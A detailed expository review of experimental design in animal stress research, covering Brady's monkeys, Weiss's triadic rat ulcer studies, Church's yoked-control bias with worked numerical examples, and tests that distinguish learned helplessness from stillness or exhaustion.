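In *Stressed out Monkeys*, an email exchange among psychology teachers, Lilienfeld (2012) calls Brady's experiment a common textbook example of bad design and says that, to his knowledge, no major researcher still takes it seriously. He also lists Jay Weiss among those who could not replicate it, which is a little unfair to Brady because Weiss used rats and different schedules. Weiss's results contradict the idea that control generally causes ulcers, but they don't show what would happen to randomly assigned monkeys on Brady's schedule. Foltz and Millett's failure to replicate the experiment is more direct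 evidence against it.

Other experimenters later measured what the stomach does while a monkey works to avoid shock. *Habituation of gastric function suppression in monkeys after repeated free-operant avoidance sessions* reports that during the first session the stomach produced less fluid and less acid than before and emptied more slowly. By the time the monkeys were avoiding shock steadily, their acid production had returned to normal. So if avoidance work does cause ulcers, excess acid during the session is unlikely to be the reason.

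### Weiss's triplets

Weiss, a psychologist at Rockefeller University, repeated the comparison with rats in *Effects of Coping Responses on Stress* (1968) and in three papers in 1971. He matched rats in groups of three, then randomly assigned one in each group to have control, one to be yoked and one to receive no shock. The random assignment removed Brady's problem, because a nervous rat, or one with a delicate stomach, was equally likely to land in any role. The same was true of traits that nobody had thought to match. Matching made the comparison more precise, since each rat could be compared with two similar animals that went through the session at the same time.

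In most of these experiments, each rat sat in a small restraining cage with electrodes fixed to its tail and a wheel within reach of its front paws. Only the controlling rat's wheel affected the shock. The unshocked rat sat in the same kind of cage.

Weiss wired the tail electrodes of the controlling and yoked rats in series, so the same current passed through both. Their shocks therefore began and ended at the same instant and had the same strength, even if one rat's skin was drier than the other's. Fixing the electrodes to the tail also kept the rats from reducing the shock by jumping or shifting their feet, as they could on an electrified floor.

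Each of Weiss's yoked rats received the same shocks as one particular partner, including when that partner performed badly, whereas the yoked dogs received shocks based on a group average.

Sessions in the 1971 experiments lasted 48 hours. Weiss then examined the rats' stomachs for lesions (damaged patches in the lining). He also recorded body weight and measured corticosterone, a hormone that rats' adrenal glands release under stress.

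The result was the reverse of Brady's. The controlling rats had fewer and less severe lesions than the yoked rats. The yoked rats also lost more weight, drank less and defecated more, a standard sign of fear in rats. Since the shocks were the same and the roles were assigned at random, the differences must have come from something about being able to respond effectively.

Macmillan's textbook illustration *Health consequences of a loss of control* shows the three rats side by side, with the explanation that an "executive" rat is no more likely to develop ulcers than one that receives no shock. This oversimplifies Weiss's work as a whole. The benefit of control depended on the details of the task, and in one arrangement control made matters worse.

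### Warning signals, punished responses and a tone

The first of the 1971 papers varied the warning that came before a shock. Some rats had no warning and, like Brady's monkeys, had to respond without knowing when the next shock was due. Others heard a single signal shortly before it. A third group had a series of signals that changed as the shock approached, rather like a clock. Controlling rats had less ulceration than their yoked partners in all three arrangements. They also did better with a warning signal than without one. The lack of a warning therefore cannot by itself explain why Brady's controlling monkeys did worse than their partners.

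Weiss also studied warning without control by giving two rats the same inescapable shocks, but only one a signal beforehand. The rat without a signal developed severe ulcers, and the other developed few. Ulcers are therefore not a specific sign of having no control, so experiments that use them to study control must give both shocked animals the same warning, as the 1971 experiment did.

In the second paper, the controlling rat could still avoid a longer or later shock by turning the wheel, but turning it now brought a brief shock immediately. Its yoked partner received the same shocks without having to make the choice. The controlling rats had more ulceration than the yoked rats, as in Brady's experiment. Unlike Brady's monkeys, the rats had been assigned to their roles at random.

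These rats had control by the definition given earlier, yet they fared worse than rats without it. An experimenter therefore cannot predict from the definition alone whether control will be good for the animal, because that also depends on what else follows the response.

The third paper instead added a harmless signal, a brief tone after each effective response. The shock schedule had no warning signal, which had been the least favourable arrangement in the first paper. With the tone, the controlling rats had very little ulceration, not far from the level in rats that had received no shock. The tone gave them no more control over the shock and only marked when they had succeeded and could expect some time in safety.

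### Coping attempts and relevant feedback

Weiss explained these results by proposing that ulceration rises with the number of coping attempts an animal makes and falls with the amount of relevant feedback those attempts produce. Relevant feedback was his term for stimuli that follow a response and that the animal does not associate with shock. An animal that makes many attempts and gets no sign that the danger has passed should therefore develop the most ulceration.

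Feedback depends on how much a response changes the rat's situation. When turning the wheel silences a warning tone, the rat moves from a situation that signals shock to one that doesn't. Without a warning, turning the wheel only resets a timer that the rat cannot see or hear. The rat still feels its own movement and can come to associate that feeling with safety, but this is a weaker signal than a tone stopping. A yoked rat gets no relevant feedback, because nothing reliably follows its responses.

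| What follows a controlling rat's response | Relevant feedback | Ulceration compared with yoked rats |
|---|---|---|
| No warning to switch off; the shock is put off or ends | Some | Less |
| A warning signal stops | More | Less |
| A separate tone marks success | A great deal | Much less |
| A brief shock | None, or worse than none | More |

The account is most useful for the last row. The yoked rats had no feedback either, so the two groups should have been about equal in that respect. But only the controlling rats had a reason to keep responding. Because they made more attempts and got nothing good from them, they should have had more ulcers, and they did.

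The evidence is stronger for the effect of feedback than for the effect of attempts. Weiss randomly assigned rats to conditions with more or less feedback, so the differences between those conditions are good evidence that feedback matters. But the rats themselves determined how many attempts they made, and Weiss found that those that turned the wheel most tended to have the most ulceration. An unusually frightened rat might well turn the wheel more and also develop more ulcers, without the turning doing it any harm. The same problem spoiled the monkey experiment. To test whether the attempts themselves do damage, an experimenter could randomly assign some rats to a wheel that needs one turn and others to a wheel that needs ten, and keep shock and feedback the same.

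An attempt is also hard to define in advance. A yoked rat may turn its wheel to try to stop the shock, or because a shock to the tail makes it scrabble with its front paws. A counter on the wheel registers both, although only the first is coping in the ordinary sense.

The experiment on warning without control raises a related difficulty. Neither rat could control the shocks, so neither had relevant feedback, yet the one with a signal had far fewer ulcers. The account can explain this if the warned rat made fewer attempts, which is plausible because a rat that can tell when shock is coming may rest at other times. But a simpler reading is that the rat could tell it was safe when there was no signal, and that safety reduces ulcers whether or not a response produced it. Later experimenters pursued this possibility by giving feedback signals to animals that had no control.

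Summarizing the rat work for general readers in *Psychological Factors in Stress and Disease*, Weiss (1972) claimed that psychological factors, rather than the physical shock, were the main cause of the ulcers. This is reasonable within these experiments, since rats that received identical shocks differed greatly in how much ulceration they developed.

### Brady's monkeys on Weiss's account

On Weiss's account, the controlling monkeys were close to the worst case, because they had to respond constantly and got little relevant feedback. The schedule gave them no warning signal to switch off and no tone to mark success, and each press postponed shock for only 20 seconds. The yoked monkeys got no relevant feedback either, but they had little reason to keep pressing, and the shocks were too rare to provoke many attempts. Weiss would therefore expect more ulcers in the controlling monkeys even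 if Brady and colleagues had assigned the animals to roles at random.

Weiss's account may also explain how the faulty assignment affected the results. The monkeys chosen as executives because they pressed soonest were probably also the ones that would go on to press most, and Weiss's account predicts that those monkeys will have the most ulcers.

This leaves two possible explanations for Brady's result. The executive monkeys may have been vulnerable from the start, and their role had no effect. Or the role may have caused the ulcers through heavy work with little feedback, and selecting vulnerable animals only made them worse. We can't distinguish these explanations using Brady's data, because the four monkeys that were quickest to press were also the four executives. The second is credible because Weiss's punished rats developed more ulceration in the controlling role even though chance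 decided which rats got it. But Foltz and Millett's monkeys had the same schedule as Brady's, with the same heavy work and lack of feedback, and didn't develop ulcers, as they should have if the schedule were sufficient to cause them. This counts against both the second explanation and Brady's own, and makes the selection of vulnerable animals look more important.

The difference in schedules may also explain why most rats with control did well when the monkeys did not. Researchers in Japan who followed Weiss's approach gave rats 200 seconds of safety for each response, ten times as long as Brady's monkeys had. A rat could therefore prevent every shock with 18 responses an hour, while a monkey needed 180. Saying only that one group "had control" leaves out this difference, which may account for most of the disagreement between the experiments.

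### Replications and awkward cases

The Japanese experiment is the most informative independent replication, because it ran for much longer and included a fourth group. Eleven rats could avoid or escape shock by pushing a flap. Eleven yoked rats received the same shocks, eleven sat in the apparatus without shock, and eleven stayed in their home cages. Each session lasted 23 hours, followed by an hour for food and rest, and the researchers repeated this for seven days. If a controlling rat let its 200 seconds run out, it and its yoked partner received shocks every 0.4 seconds until it pushed the flap.

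The yoked rats developed more severe stomach lesions than any of the other three groups. The controlling rats had pushed the flap more often than their yoked partners, so responding often evidently did not harm them when the responses worked. Weiss's account can explain this if the feedback outweighed the effort. But it could also explain the opposite result, by attributing more ulcers in controlling animals to their effort. It is hard to use the account to predict which result will occur unless feedback and effort can be put on a common scale beforehand.

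The controlling and yoked rats did not differ in weight loss, although the controlling rats ate and drank somewhat more. Both groups differed in weight loss from both unshocked groups. Weiss had found that yoked rats lost more weight than controlling rats. Over a week of nearly continuous sessions, the shock and the disruption of feeding may have reduced the weight of all the shocked rats so much that control made no visible difference. Weight loss seems to be a less dependable sign of lack of control than stomach lesions.

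Appetite has been disputed as a measure. In 1948, Mowrer and Viek shocked rats while the rats were eating. Those that could end the shock by jumping in the air ate more afterwards than those that could not. Later experimenters disagreed about whether the result was sound.

Experimenters cannot ethically set out to cause ulcers in people, so they have measured blood pressure instead. Hokanson, DeGood and colleagues (1971) had volunteers match symbols while receiving a shock about every 45 seconds. Some could take a break whenever they liked, while their yoked partners got breaks at the same times without choosing them. The yoked volunteers had consistently higher blood pressure. However, choosing when to rest is quite different from being able to stop a shock, and other studies of bodily arousal in people gave mixed results.

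A later experiment by Weiss is hard to reconcile with his account. In *Attenuation of gastric lesions by psychological aspect of aggression in rats*, Weiss, Pohorecky and Salman (1976) gave 80 rats the same shocks, either alone or in pairs. Rats shocked in pairs often fight. Those that fought had fewer stomach lesions than those shocked alone, even when a barrier kept them from touching each other. Fighting did not affect the shock, so if it counts as a coping attempt, it produced no relevant feedback and by his account should have made the ulcers worse. Weiss and colleagues concluded that displaying the behaviour was itself protective. If they are right, an animal's activity can lower ulceration as well as raise it, and a count of responses is not enough to predict which will happen.

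In a triadic experiment, the controlling rat has a wheel that works, so it has something to do during shock, while the yoked rat may give up on its wheel and do nothing. If some kinds of activity protect the stomach, part of the benefit of control might come from the activity it encourages. That benefit would still result from having control, because the rats were assigned at random, but it might not depend on the rat knowing that its responses worked.

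### What an ulcer measures

Stomach lesions have a major advantage over failure in a shuttle box as a measure of the effects of uncontrollable shock. They develop during or soon after the treatment, so the experimenter does not need a second task in which the animal must learn a new response. A critic therefore cannot object that the yoked animal learned to keep still in the harness and carried that habit into the test. As far as anyone knows, keeping still does not cause stomach lesions. When yoked rats have more lesions than their partners, lack of control has affected their bodies, regardless of what they learned.

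For the same reason, lesions reveal nothing directly about learning. They cannot show that an animal expects its responses to be useless. A rat with a badly damaged stomach might learn to escape perfectly well the next day, and a dog that sits through shock in a shuttle box might have a healthy one. The theory of learned helplessness makes its main prediction about the second kind of outcome. Weiss's ulcers fit the theory's general picture of uncontrollable shock as especially harmful, but they would fit many other theories too. (Weiss's own explanation of the passivity was a temporary shortage of noradrenaline in the brain.)

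*Behavioral, neuroendocrine, and immunological outcomes of escapable or inescapable shocks* reports that repeated escapable and inescapable shocks led to marked differences in later behaviour, but none in hormonal and immune measures. Baratta and colleagues likewise list stress hormones among the reactions that control does not change. No single bodily measure captures stress, so an experimenter might conclude that control makes no difference after measuring only corticosterone, or a large difference after measuring only ulcers or only escape.

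Ulcers also have many causes other than shock. Overmier and Murison point out that hours of physical restraint alone can produce them in rats, as can a feeding schedule that leads rats to run for long periods in a wheel. All three of Weiss's rats sat in restraining cages, so comparing the shocked rats with the unshocked one controls for damage from restraint. The Japanese experiment also had a home-cage group, so the experimenter could measure the effect of confinement in the apparatus by itself.

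Timing is another difficulty. *Effect of multiple stress procedures on monkey gastroduodenal mucosa* reports that monkeys developed lesions under several kinds of stress, including shock avoidance. The stomach lesions usually disappeared within a few days even though the stress continued. Some lesions in the duodenum, the first part of the intestine, disappeared as quickly, but in two monkeys they lasted more than a week. An examination after death records the state of the stomach on only one day. If controlling animals heal faster than yoked ones, or develop lesions earlier, the difference between the groups will depend on which day the experimenter chooses. Examining all the rats in a triplet after the same delay keeps the comparison fair, but experimenters would have to examine separate groups at different times to learn whether control prevents lesions or speeds up healing.

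Views on what the experiments mean for human ulcers have changed a good deal since Weiss's time. In the 1980s, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall linked ulcers to a stomach bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, and antibiotics became the usual treatment. They won a Nobel Prize for this work in 2005. Many doctors then dismissed psychological causes altogether, which Overmier and Murison think went too far. Using a survey of the population of San Marino, they calculate that 18% of people who had been infected had an ulcer, compared with 8% of those who had not. The risk was therefore more than twice as high among infected people, but 82% of them had no ulcer, so other factors must also affect who gets one. Such a survey also cannot show whether the infection came before the ulcer.

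The rat results still hold. Chance decided which rats were yoked, so a bacterium could explain why they had more lesions than their partners only if lack of control made an infection worse, which would itself be an effect of control. Overmier and Murison conclude in their review that, of the psychological causes proposed between the 1950s and the 1970s, only an environment that is both unpredictable and uncontrollable held up reliably in animals. That describes the situation of a yoked rat with no warning signal, but only partly that of Brady's controlling monkeys, which could not predict the next shock but could nearly always prevent it.

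## Checking whether the yoke itself creates a difference

Random assignment and matched shocks are not enough to show that control explains why Weiss's yoked rats did worse. The psychologist Russell Church had already explained why in *Systematic Effect of Random Error in the Yoked Control Design* (1964). He argued that even when the shocks match perfectly, chance differences between animals can produce a consistent difference between groups. An animal that feels shock more may end it sooner, so the length of its shocks suits its own sensitivity. Its yoked partner gets shocks of the same length, however sensitive it is.

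### An example in which control has no effect

Suppose half of all animals have a sensitivity of 3 and end each shock in 2 seconds when they have control. The other half have a sensitivity of 1 and take 6 seconds. Suppose also that the harm from a shock is sensitivity multiplied by duration, whether or not the animal has control. Every animal with control then suffers a harm of 6 (3 × 2 or 1 × 6).

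If the experimenter pairs the animals at random, four kinds of pair are equally common:

| Yoked animal's sensitivity | Controlling animal's sensitivity | Length of shock, in seconds | Harm to yoked animal | Harm to controlling animal |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Average: 2** | **2** | **4** | **8** | **6** |

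The two groups have the same average sensitivity and receive the same shocks, but the yoked animals suffer a third more harm. Control has no effect in this example, but an experimenter would conclude that it protects the animals.

The averages don't show how much the yoked animals vary. Half fare exactly as well as their partners, a quarter fare much worse and a quarter much better. This matters if the test only records whether an animal passes or fails. If animals fail when harm exceeds 10, a quarter of the yoked animals fail and none of the controlling ones do. If the threshold is 5 instead, all the controlling animals fail but only three quarters of the yoked ones do, so control looks harmful.

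### The size and direction of the bias

Let S be an animal's sensitivity, D the length of the shocks it takes when it has control, and E[ ] an average over animals. The average harm in the controlling group is

E[S × D] = E[S] × E[D] + Cov(S, D).

The last term, the covariance, measures how much sensitivity and shock duration vary together. To calculate it, we multiply each animal's difference from the average sensitivity by its difference from the average duration, and average the products across animals. It is negative when more sensitive animals tend to get shorter shocks.

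Random pairing makes a yoked animal's sensitivity unrelated to its partner's speed, so the average harm in the yoked group is just E[S] × E[D]. Therefore

yoked harm − controlling harm = −Cov(S, D).

In the example, a sensitive animal has a sensitivity 1 above average and a shock duration 2 seconds below average, while an insensitive animal has a sensitivity 1 below average and a duration 2 seconds above. Multiplying the two deviations gives −2 for each animal, so the covariance is −2 and the yoked animals suffer 2 more units of harm.

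Giving every yoked animal the group's average shock, as Seligman and Maier did with their dogs, does not remove this difference. All the yoked animals would get 4 seconds of shock, the sensitive ones would suffer a harm of 12 and the others 4, and the average harm would still be 8. But half of them would exceed a harm of 10, compared with a quarter under individual pairing, so averaging the shock can make the bias look larger when the experimenter counts failures.

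The bias reverses if the more sensitive animals are slower to end the shock, perhaps because strong pain makes them freeze or thrash. If the sensitive animals took 6 seconds and the others 2, the controlling animals would suffer 18 and 2, an average of 10, while the yoked average would stay at 8. The bias arises only if an extra second of shock harms a sensitive animal more than an insensitive one, which seems likely enough. If the effects of sensitivity and duration simply add up, the averages are unbiased, because both groups have the same average sensitivity and the same average duration.

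Church's second argument concerned changes within a single animal. An animal may be more sensitive to shock at some moments than at others, and an animal with control can end the shock faster at those moments. Its partner can't, and may get a long shock just when it is most sensitive. The same formula applies, with individual shocks in place of animals, so two animals that are equally sensitive on average could still suffer harms of 6 and 8.

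### Eyelids and headless cockroaches

Church was criticizing experiments that used yoked subjects to demonstrate learning. In one, Moore and Gormezano (1961) gave people a signal followed by a puff of air to the eye. Some participants could prevent the puff by closing the eyelid in time. Each had a yoked partner who received a puff whenever that participant did, whether or not the partner blinked. The participants who could prevent the puff came to blink at the signal more often, apparently because blinking prevented it.

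According to Church, the difference could arise without any such learning. People may blink at the signal because a puff regularly follows it, and some may need more puffs than others before they start blinking. A slow learner who can prevent the puff keeps receiving puffs until the blinking starts, whereas a slow learner yoked to a fast one stops receiving them before having had enough.

Cormier (1974) tested this in three eyelid-conditioning experiments on a total of 228 rabbits. He tried several ways of removing the mismatch, including matching animals before yoking them, yoking several animals to one partner, and having animals serve in both roles. He concluded that the difference between the avoidance and yoked rabbits was due to bias, and suggested that the same might be true in other research. So the problem does occur in practice, at least where the controlling animal can affect how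 many shocks or puffs it gets.

Another dispute concerned headless cockroaches, which seemed able to learn to hold up a leg to avoid shock. Biologists had hoped to use them to study learning in a very simple nervous system. Willner (1978), in *What does the headless cockroach remember?*, left each insect with only one leg and hung it by its back over a dish of salt water. The trained cockroach received a shock every second while its leg touched the water, and its yoked partner received shocks at the same moments. In the easier version of the task, the trained insects' legs were in the water for about 7 seconds a minute during the first 15 minutes of training, compared with about 42 for the yoked insects.

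This apparent learning may instead come from the yoked design, because shock also makes the leg jerk upward by reflex. If a trained cockroach has a weak reflex, the shocks continue until its leg comes up. If a yoked cockroach has a weak reflex and its partner has a strong one, the shocks stop while its own leg is still in the water. When the yoked cockroach lifts its leg, nothing changes for its partner. Church and Lerner raised this objection in 1976.

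Willner also trained cockroaches to keep the leg in the water rather than lift it. With very brief shocks, which usually made the leg rise, they kept it there about 19 seconds more per minute than their yoked partners did, so a simple lifting reflex can't explain the difference. Longer shocks increased the difference to about 30 seconds per minute, but they also pushed the leg down, so some of that difference may have been reflex. The insects showed no sign of remembering the correct response 15 minutes later. Willner thought it safest to keep an open mind about whether they had learned anything.

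Experimenters still use the yoke for this purpose. In *Escape and avoidance learning in the earthworm Eisenia hortensis* (2014), "master" worms could turn off a bright light by moving more, while yoked worms could not affect it. The experimenters concluded that the master worms had learned to do this within 12 trials. Church's question applies here too, because worms may differ in how strongly light makes them move.

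### Does it matter which group is the control group?

Maier and Seligman wrote in a footnote that Church had objected to using yoked animals as the control group in studies of learning. They considered the objection irrelevant to helplessness experiments because the yoked animals in those experiments are the experimental group and the other two groups are the controls.

The reply is partly right. In the cockroach experiment, the yoke is still operating while the experimenter measures the behaviour, so a difference in reflexes can affect the result directly. In the dog experiment, the dogs were no longer yoked during the test, and they all faced the same task. A mismatch in the harness could affect the test only if it caused harm that lasted until the next day. If it did, renaming the groups would not help, because in the invented example the yoked animals suffer 8 and their partners 6 whichever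 group the experimenter calls the control.

Other psychologists soon applied Church's argument to helplessness. Levis (1976) used the version about moment-to-moment changes, and Costello (1978) used the version about differences between animals. Two decades after the footnote, Drugan, Basile and colleagues, in *Analysis of the importance of controllable versus uncontrollable stress*, were still warning users of the triadic design about the same problem.

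The untreated dogs are better evidence than the footnote. If failures in the shuttle box rose in proportion to harm, dogs that could control the shock should have failed noticeably more often than untreated dogs. In the example, they would show three quarters of the yoked dogs' deficit. In 1967, the yoked dogs averaged 5 more failures than the untreated dogs, while the controlling dogs averaged only 0.38 more, about one thirteenth of the yoked dogs' deficit.

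Suppose again that two kinds of animal are equally common, and that each controlling animal ends the shock once it has suffered the same amount of harm. If one kind is r times as sensitive as the other, the ratio of yoked to controlling harm is (1 + r)² / 4r. With r = 3, this gives the example's ratio of 8 to 6. For a ratio of 13 to 1, the sensitive dogs would have to be about fifty times as sensitive as the others. The figure of 0.38 is a rough estimate because each group had only eight dogs, but even if the true figure were 1.5, the sensitive dogs would have to be eleven times as sensitive.

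A critic can avoid this difficulty by assuming that harm has no effect until it passes a threshold. Suppose three quarters of dogs have a sensitivity of 3 and end the shock in 2 seconds, and the rest have a sensitivity of 1 and take 6 seconds. The average shock then lasts 3 seconds. If harm is sensitivity times duration, every controlling dog suffers a harm of 6. Among yoked dogs given shocks of average length, the sensitive ones suffer 9 and the others 3. If dogs fail the test when harm exceeds 8, six of eight yoked dogs will fail and no controlling dogs will, which is what Seligman and Maier found.

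Overmier and Seligman's results for dogs given only 64 half-second shocks are a reason to doubt this version of the critic's explanation. Even the fastest controlling dog probably took more than half a second to press the panel on most trials, so an equally sensitive dog should have suffered less from the half-second shocks. Yet the dogs given half-second shocks failed about twice as often as the controlling dogs. This does not refute the explanation, because the comparison is between two separate experiments and the half-second group did not fail reliably more often than unshocked dogs.

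### Two yoked chicks for each controlling chick

In *Learned helplessness in chickens*, Job (1987) tested Costello's version directly, using 40 randomly assigned chicks that were one or two days old. In each set of four, a controlling chick could end each of 45 shocks by jumping onto a perch. Two yoked chicks received exactly the same shocks, but their perches were electrified, so jumping onto them gave no relief. The fourth chick received no shock. The next day, all the chicks had ten trials in which they could escape or avoid shock by crossing a box.

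One chick had an accident before the test, so Job excluded its whole set of four, leaving nine sets. The yoked chicks failed to escape on 53% of trials, the controlling chicks on 21% and the unshocked chicks on 3%.

Job reasoned that if some feature of the shocks, such as their length, had caused the damage, two chicks yoked to the same partner should have performed similarly. But their results were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.02 for the time they took to cross and −0.03 for the number of failures.

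This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two yoked chicks share their shocks but not their sensitivity. In the invented example, harm correlates at only 0.44 between two animals with the same partner. With nine pairs, a measured correlation of 0.02 is compatible with a true one between about −0.65 and 0.68, so the experiment could easily have missed a correlation of 0.44.

Job's other result is more convincing. By Job's count, 16 of the 18 yoked chicks showed the helplessness effect. If the mismatch were responsible, a yoked chick should do worse than its partner only when it is the more sensitive of the two. With random assignment, that should happen in at most half of the pairings, or about 9 of 18. If the true rate were half, 16 or more affected chicks would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The two chicks in a set are not fully independent, but even if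 each set counts as one case, eight affected sets out of nine would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

The limit of one half applies to Job's chicks because each yoked chick received the shocks of a particular partner. The yoked dogs in the 1967 experiment received shocks matched to a group average, which could be too long for most of them at once, so the limit does not apply to them. Job's experiment, though small, is therefore better evidence on this point than the original.

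Job pointed out that the results did not address Church's argument about changes in sensitivity from moment to moment. Two chicks with the same partner could be unusually sensitive at different times, so the lack of a correlation between them is not evidence against Church's argument.

### What an experimenter can do about it

Random assignment, which Brady's experiment lacked, is necessary but not enough. It makes the two groups equally sensitive on average, but a yoked animal can still be more or less sensitive than its partner.

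An experimenter could instead measure sensitivity first, pair animals with similar scores, and then choose at random which of each pair gets control. Perfect matching removes the bias from differences between animals, and imperfect matching reduces it in proportion to the correlation between partners' sensitivities. With a correlation of 0.5, the 2 units of extra harm in the example become 1. However, measuring an animal's sensitivity to shock usually requires giving it uncontrollable shocks, though a few weak ones may not matter much. Matching on average sensitivity also doesn't correct for changes in sensitivity from moment to moment.

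Making the shocks the same length for both the controlling and the yoked animals would deal with both of Church's arguments, but fixing the length only for the yoked group would not help. An experimenter could end the shock at exactly 5 seconds if the animal presses before then, and at 30 seconds if it doesn't. Every animal that presses in time would then get a 5-second shock, however quickly it pressed. The drawback is that the connection between pressing and relief would be less obvious. Maier and Seligman describe rats that had already learned to escape and continued to do so when the shock ended 3 seconds after they crossed the box, so animals can cope with some delay. Controlling animals that don't press in time would still receive longer shocks, and the experimenter would have to report how many there were.

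Another remedy is to exchange roles, so that each animal is sometimes in control and sometimes yoked. The experimenter can then compare an animal with itself, but only if its first role doesn't affect its behavior in the second. Willner found that this effect can be large. When previously yoked cockroaches were put in control, they received more shocks than inexperienced ones had. This was still true an hour later, but the difference was no longer significant after three hours. By contrast, cockroaches that had already learned one leg position learned the opposite one normally after a 15-minute break. Because the two orders have different effects, averaging them would not cancel the effects of experience. In dogs, having control first also affects the second role, because early escape training protected them from the effects of later inescapable shock.

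Replaying an animal's own earlier shocks to it, which Cormier called self-yoking, has the same difficulty, since the animal always has control first. It may also have become more or less sensitive by the time of the replay. (With AI agents, an experimenter can avoid the problem of order by giving the two roles to identical copies.)

Leaving animals out of the analysis can change or even reverse the bias. Suppose the experimenter in the invented example drops every controlling animal that takes 6 seconds, along with its yoked partner, on the grounds that the controlling animal never learned properly. The remaining controlling animals all have a sensitivity of 3 and suffer a harm of 6. Their yoked partners still have an average sensitivity of 2 but now receive only 2-second shocks, so their average harm is 4 and control looks harmful. If the experimenter drops the slow controlling animals but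 keeps their partners, the average harm stays at 6 for the controlling animals and 8 for the yoked ones.

Unlike Seligman and Maier, Job kept a controlling animal that had not learned to escape, in order to avoid a biased sample. The animal, a chick, had escaped on only 3 of 45 trials, but its later test result was not unusual for the controlling group. An experimenter who leaves animals out should report how long their shocks lasted and how they did on the test, and repeat the analysis with them included.

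The experimenter could also record how strongly each animal reacts to the first shock, before its role can affect the reaction, and then check whether the controlling animals that reacted most ended their shocks soonest. If they did, the yoke probably made control look more beneficial than it was. If they were the slowest, it probably made control look less beneficial. A strong reaction is only a rough sign of sensitivity, so finding no relationship would not rule out a bias.

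## Choosing a test that separates failure to learn from stillness or exhaustion

An experimenter may assign animals at random, match their shocks and rule out a biased yoke, and still not know why the yoked animals fail the test. The animals may expect that nothing they do will end the shock, they may have acquired a habit of keeping still when it comes on, or the earlier shocks may have left them unable to move enough to pass. Psychologists argued about these explanations throughout the 1970s, mostly with evidence from rats, and many of their disagreements depended on the task used in the test.

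### What each explanation predicts

According to Maier and Seligman, helpless animals are less inclined to try a response and slower to notice when one works. That slowness leads to the theory's most distinctive prediction, that yoked animals should have the most trouble when the connection between response and relief is hard to see, even if the response takes little effort.

An animal that has learned to keep still should have trouble running or jumping, but not with a response that needs almost no movement. An exhausted animal should have more trouble with responses that take more effort, and the trouble should disappear as its body recovers.

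| Change to the experiment | If yoked animals expect responses to be useless | If they have learned to keep still | If they cannot move enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect of the response is harder to notice | Larger deficit | No change | No change |
| The response takes more effort | Little change | Larger deficit | Larger deficit |
| The response is very small, such as poking the nose through a hole | Deficit if the effect is hard to notice | No deficit, perhaps an advantage | No deficit |
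| Several days pass before the test | Deficit remains | Deficit remains | Deficit disappears |
| The animals have many sessions of shock | Deficit remains or grows | Deficit remains or grows | Deficit disappears if the body adapts |

The delay before the test is the least decisive of these, because Maier and Seligman could attribute the dogs' recovery after two days to older memories of having control.

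### Rats that cross too easily

Early attempts to repeat the dog result with rats mostly failed. After inescapable shock, rats were at most a little slow on their first few trials in a shuttle box. Maier, Albin and Testa (1973) traced this to how quickly inexperienced rats cross the box. On the first trial, their rats crossed an average of 2.67 seconds after the shock began, whereas inexperienced dogs had taken about 30 seconds. The rats were no faster after 30 trials. A shocked rat seems to run whether or not it has learned that running helps. Even when crossing had no effect on the shock, inexperienced rats kept crossing quickly for about ten trials.

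A rat has little to learn when a single crossing of the box ends the shock. Maier, Albin and Testa made their rats run across the box and back to end it. Half of the rats that had earlier received inescapable shock never learned to do this, while all the rats in the comparison group did. The experimenters first gave every rat five single-crossing trials, because even some unshocked rats fail the harder task without them.

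Seligman and Beagley reported a similar result with a lever in *Learned helplessness in the rat* (1975). Inescapable shock interfered with escape when the rats had to press three times, but not when they had to press fewer. In another test the rats had to jump up to escape, and the unshocked rats failed too, so the test could not show whether shock had done any harm. Maier and Seligman admitted they could not explain why two crossings revealed the effect but two lever presses did not.

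Even the single-crossing test can reveal a difference if crossing later no longer ends the shock. In *Prior exposure to inescapable electric shock in rats*, Testa, Juraska and Maier (1974) trained rats to cross once, then gave them shocks that continued even if they crossed. Rats that had earlier received inescapable shock learned to cross as quickly as the others but gave up sooner. A second experiment traced this difference to the inescapability of the earlier shock.

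*Escape acquisition following inescapable shock in the rat* (Kelsey, 1977) provided the clearest independent confirmation. Kelsey used all three groups and shocked the rats' tails in one apparatus and their feet in another. The yoked rats did as well as the others when escape took one crossing. When it took two, the yoked rats escaped on 20.6 of 25 trials, compared with 24.4 for the controlling rats and 23.0 for the unshocked rats. This deficit was much smaller than the one seen in dogs. Kelsey counted it as only the second result in rats attributable entirely to lack of control.

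### A break in the shock and a delay at its end

Crossing twice takes more effort than crossing once and exposes the rat to more shock. It also hides the connection between running and relief, because the first crossing doesn't stop the shock. Maier and Testa (1975) tested which of these differences mattered.

In one experiment, Maier and Testa kept the two crossings but interrupted the shock for one second after the first. The rat still had to run just as far, and the amount of shock hardly changed. Rats that had earlier received inescapable shock learned as well as rats that had not. In the other experiment, the rat had to cross only once, but the shock continued for a second after it had crossed. This severely slowed the rats with earlier inescapable shock and had no effect on the others. Maier and Testa also ran a control procedure, which showed that the extra second of shock was not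 itself the cause.

Neither exhaustion nor a habit of stillness readily explains why the same movement becomes harder when its effect is delayed by a second. Maier and Seligman considered these experiments conclusive evidence that inescapable shock impairs learning as well as motivation.

The experiment with the delay is the stronger of the two. In the other, the interruption marked the first crossing as a success, but the shock then had to start again, and the start of a shock makes rats run. The second crossing might therefore have been another automatic, unlearned reaction. Maier and Seligman describe both experiments as comparisons with rats that had no earlier inescapable shock, so neither comparison alone can separate the effect of lacking control from the effect of the shock itself.

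Jackson, Tomie and Maier used sound to avoid the problem of restarting the shock. When a tenth-of-a-second burst of noise followed each lever press, rats with earlier inescapable shock quickly learned to press three times. Kelsey instead made the first of two crossings harder to notice, by removing a light that had marked it and making a brief gap in the shock less likely. Three days after inescapable shock, rats escaped on only 13.6 of 25 trials, against 23.4 for unshocked rats, a far larger deficit than Kelsey had found with the light in place.

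### Learning to keep still

Bracewell and Black (1974) thought that struggling might make shock hurt more, especially for an animal in a harness, so the animal would learn to hold still. This could explain why animals that can control the shock do well later. They have a response that ends the shock completely, so they don't need one that only eases it.

To test whether punishing movement could produce a deficit, Bracewell and Black made the shock stronger the more a rat moved. These rats later took an average of 9.1 seconds to cross a shuttle box, compared with 2.4 seconds for control rats and 21.5 seconds for rats that had received inescapable shock while restrained. Punishing movement therefore reproduced only part of the slowing seen after inescapable shock.

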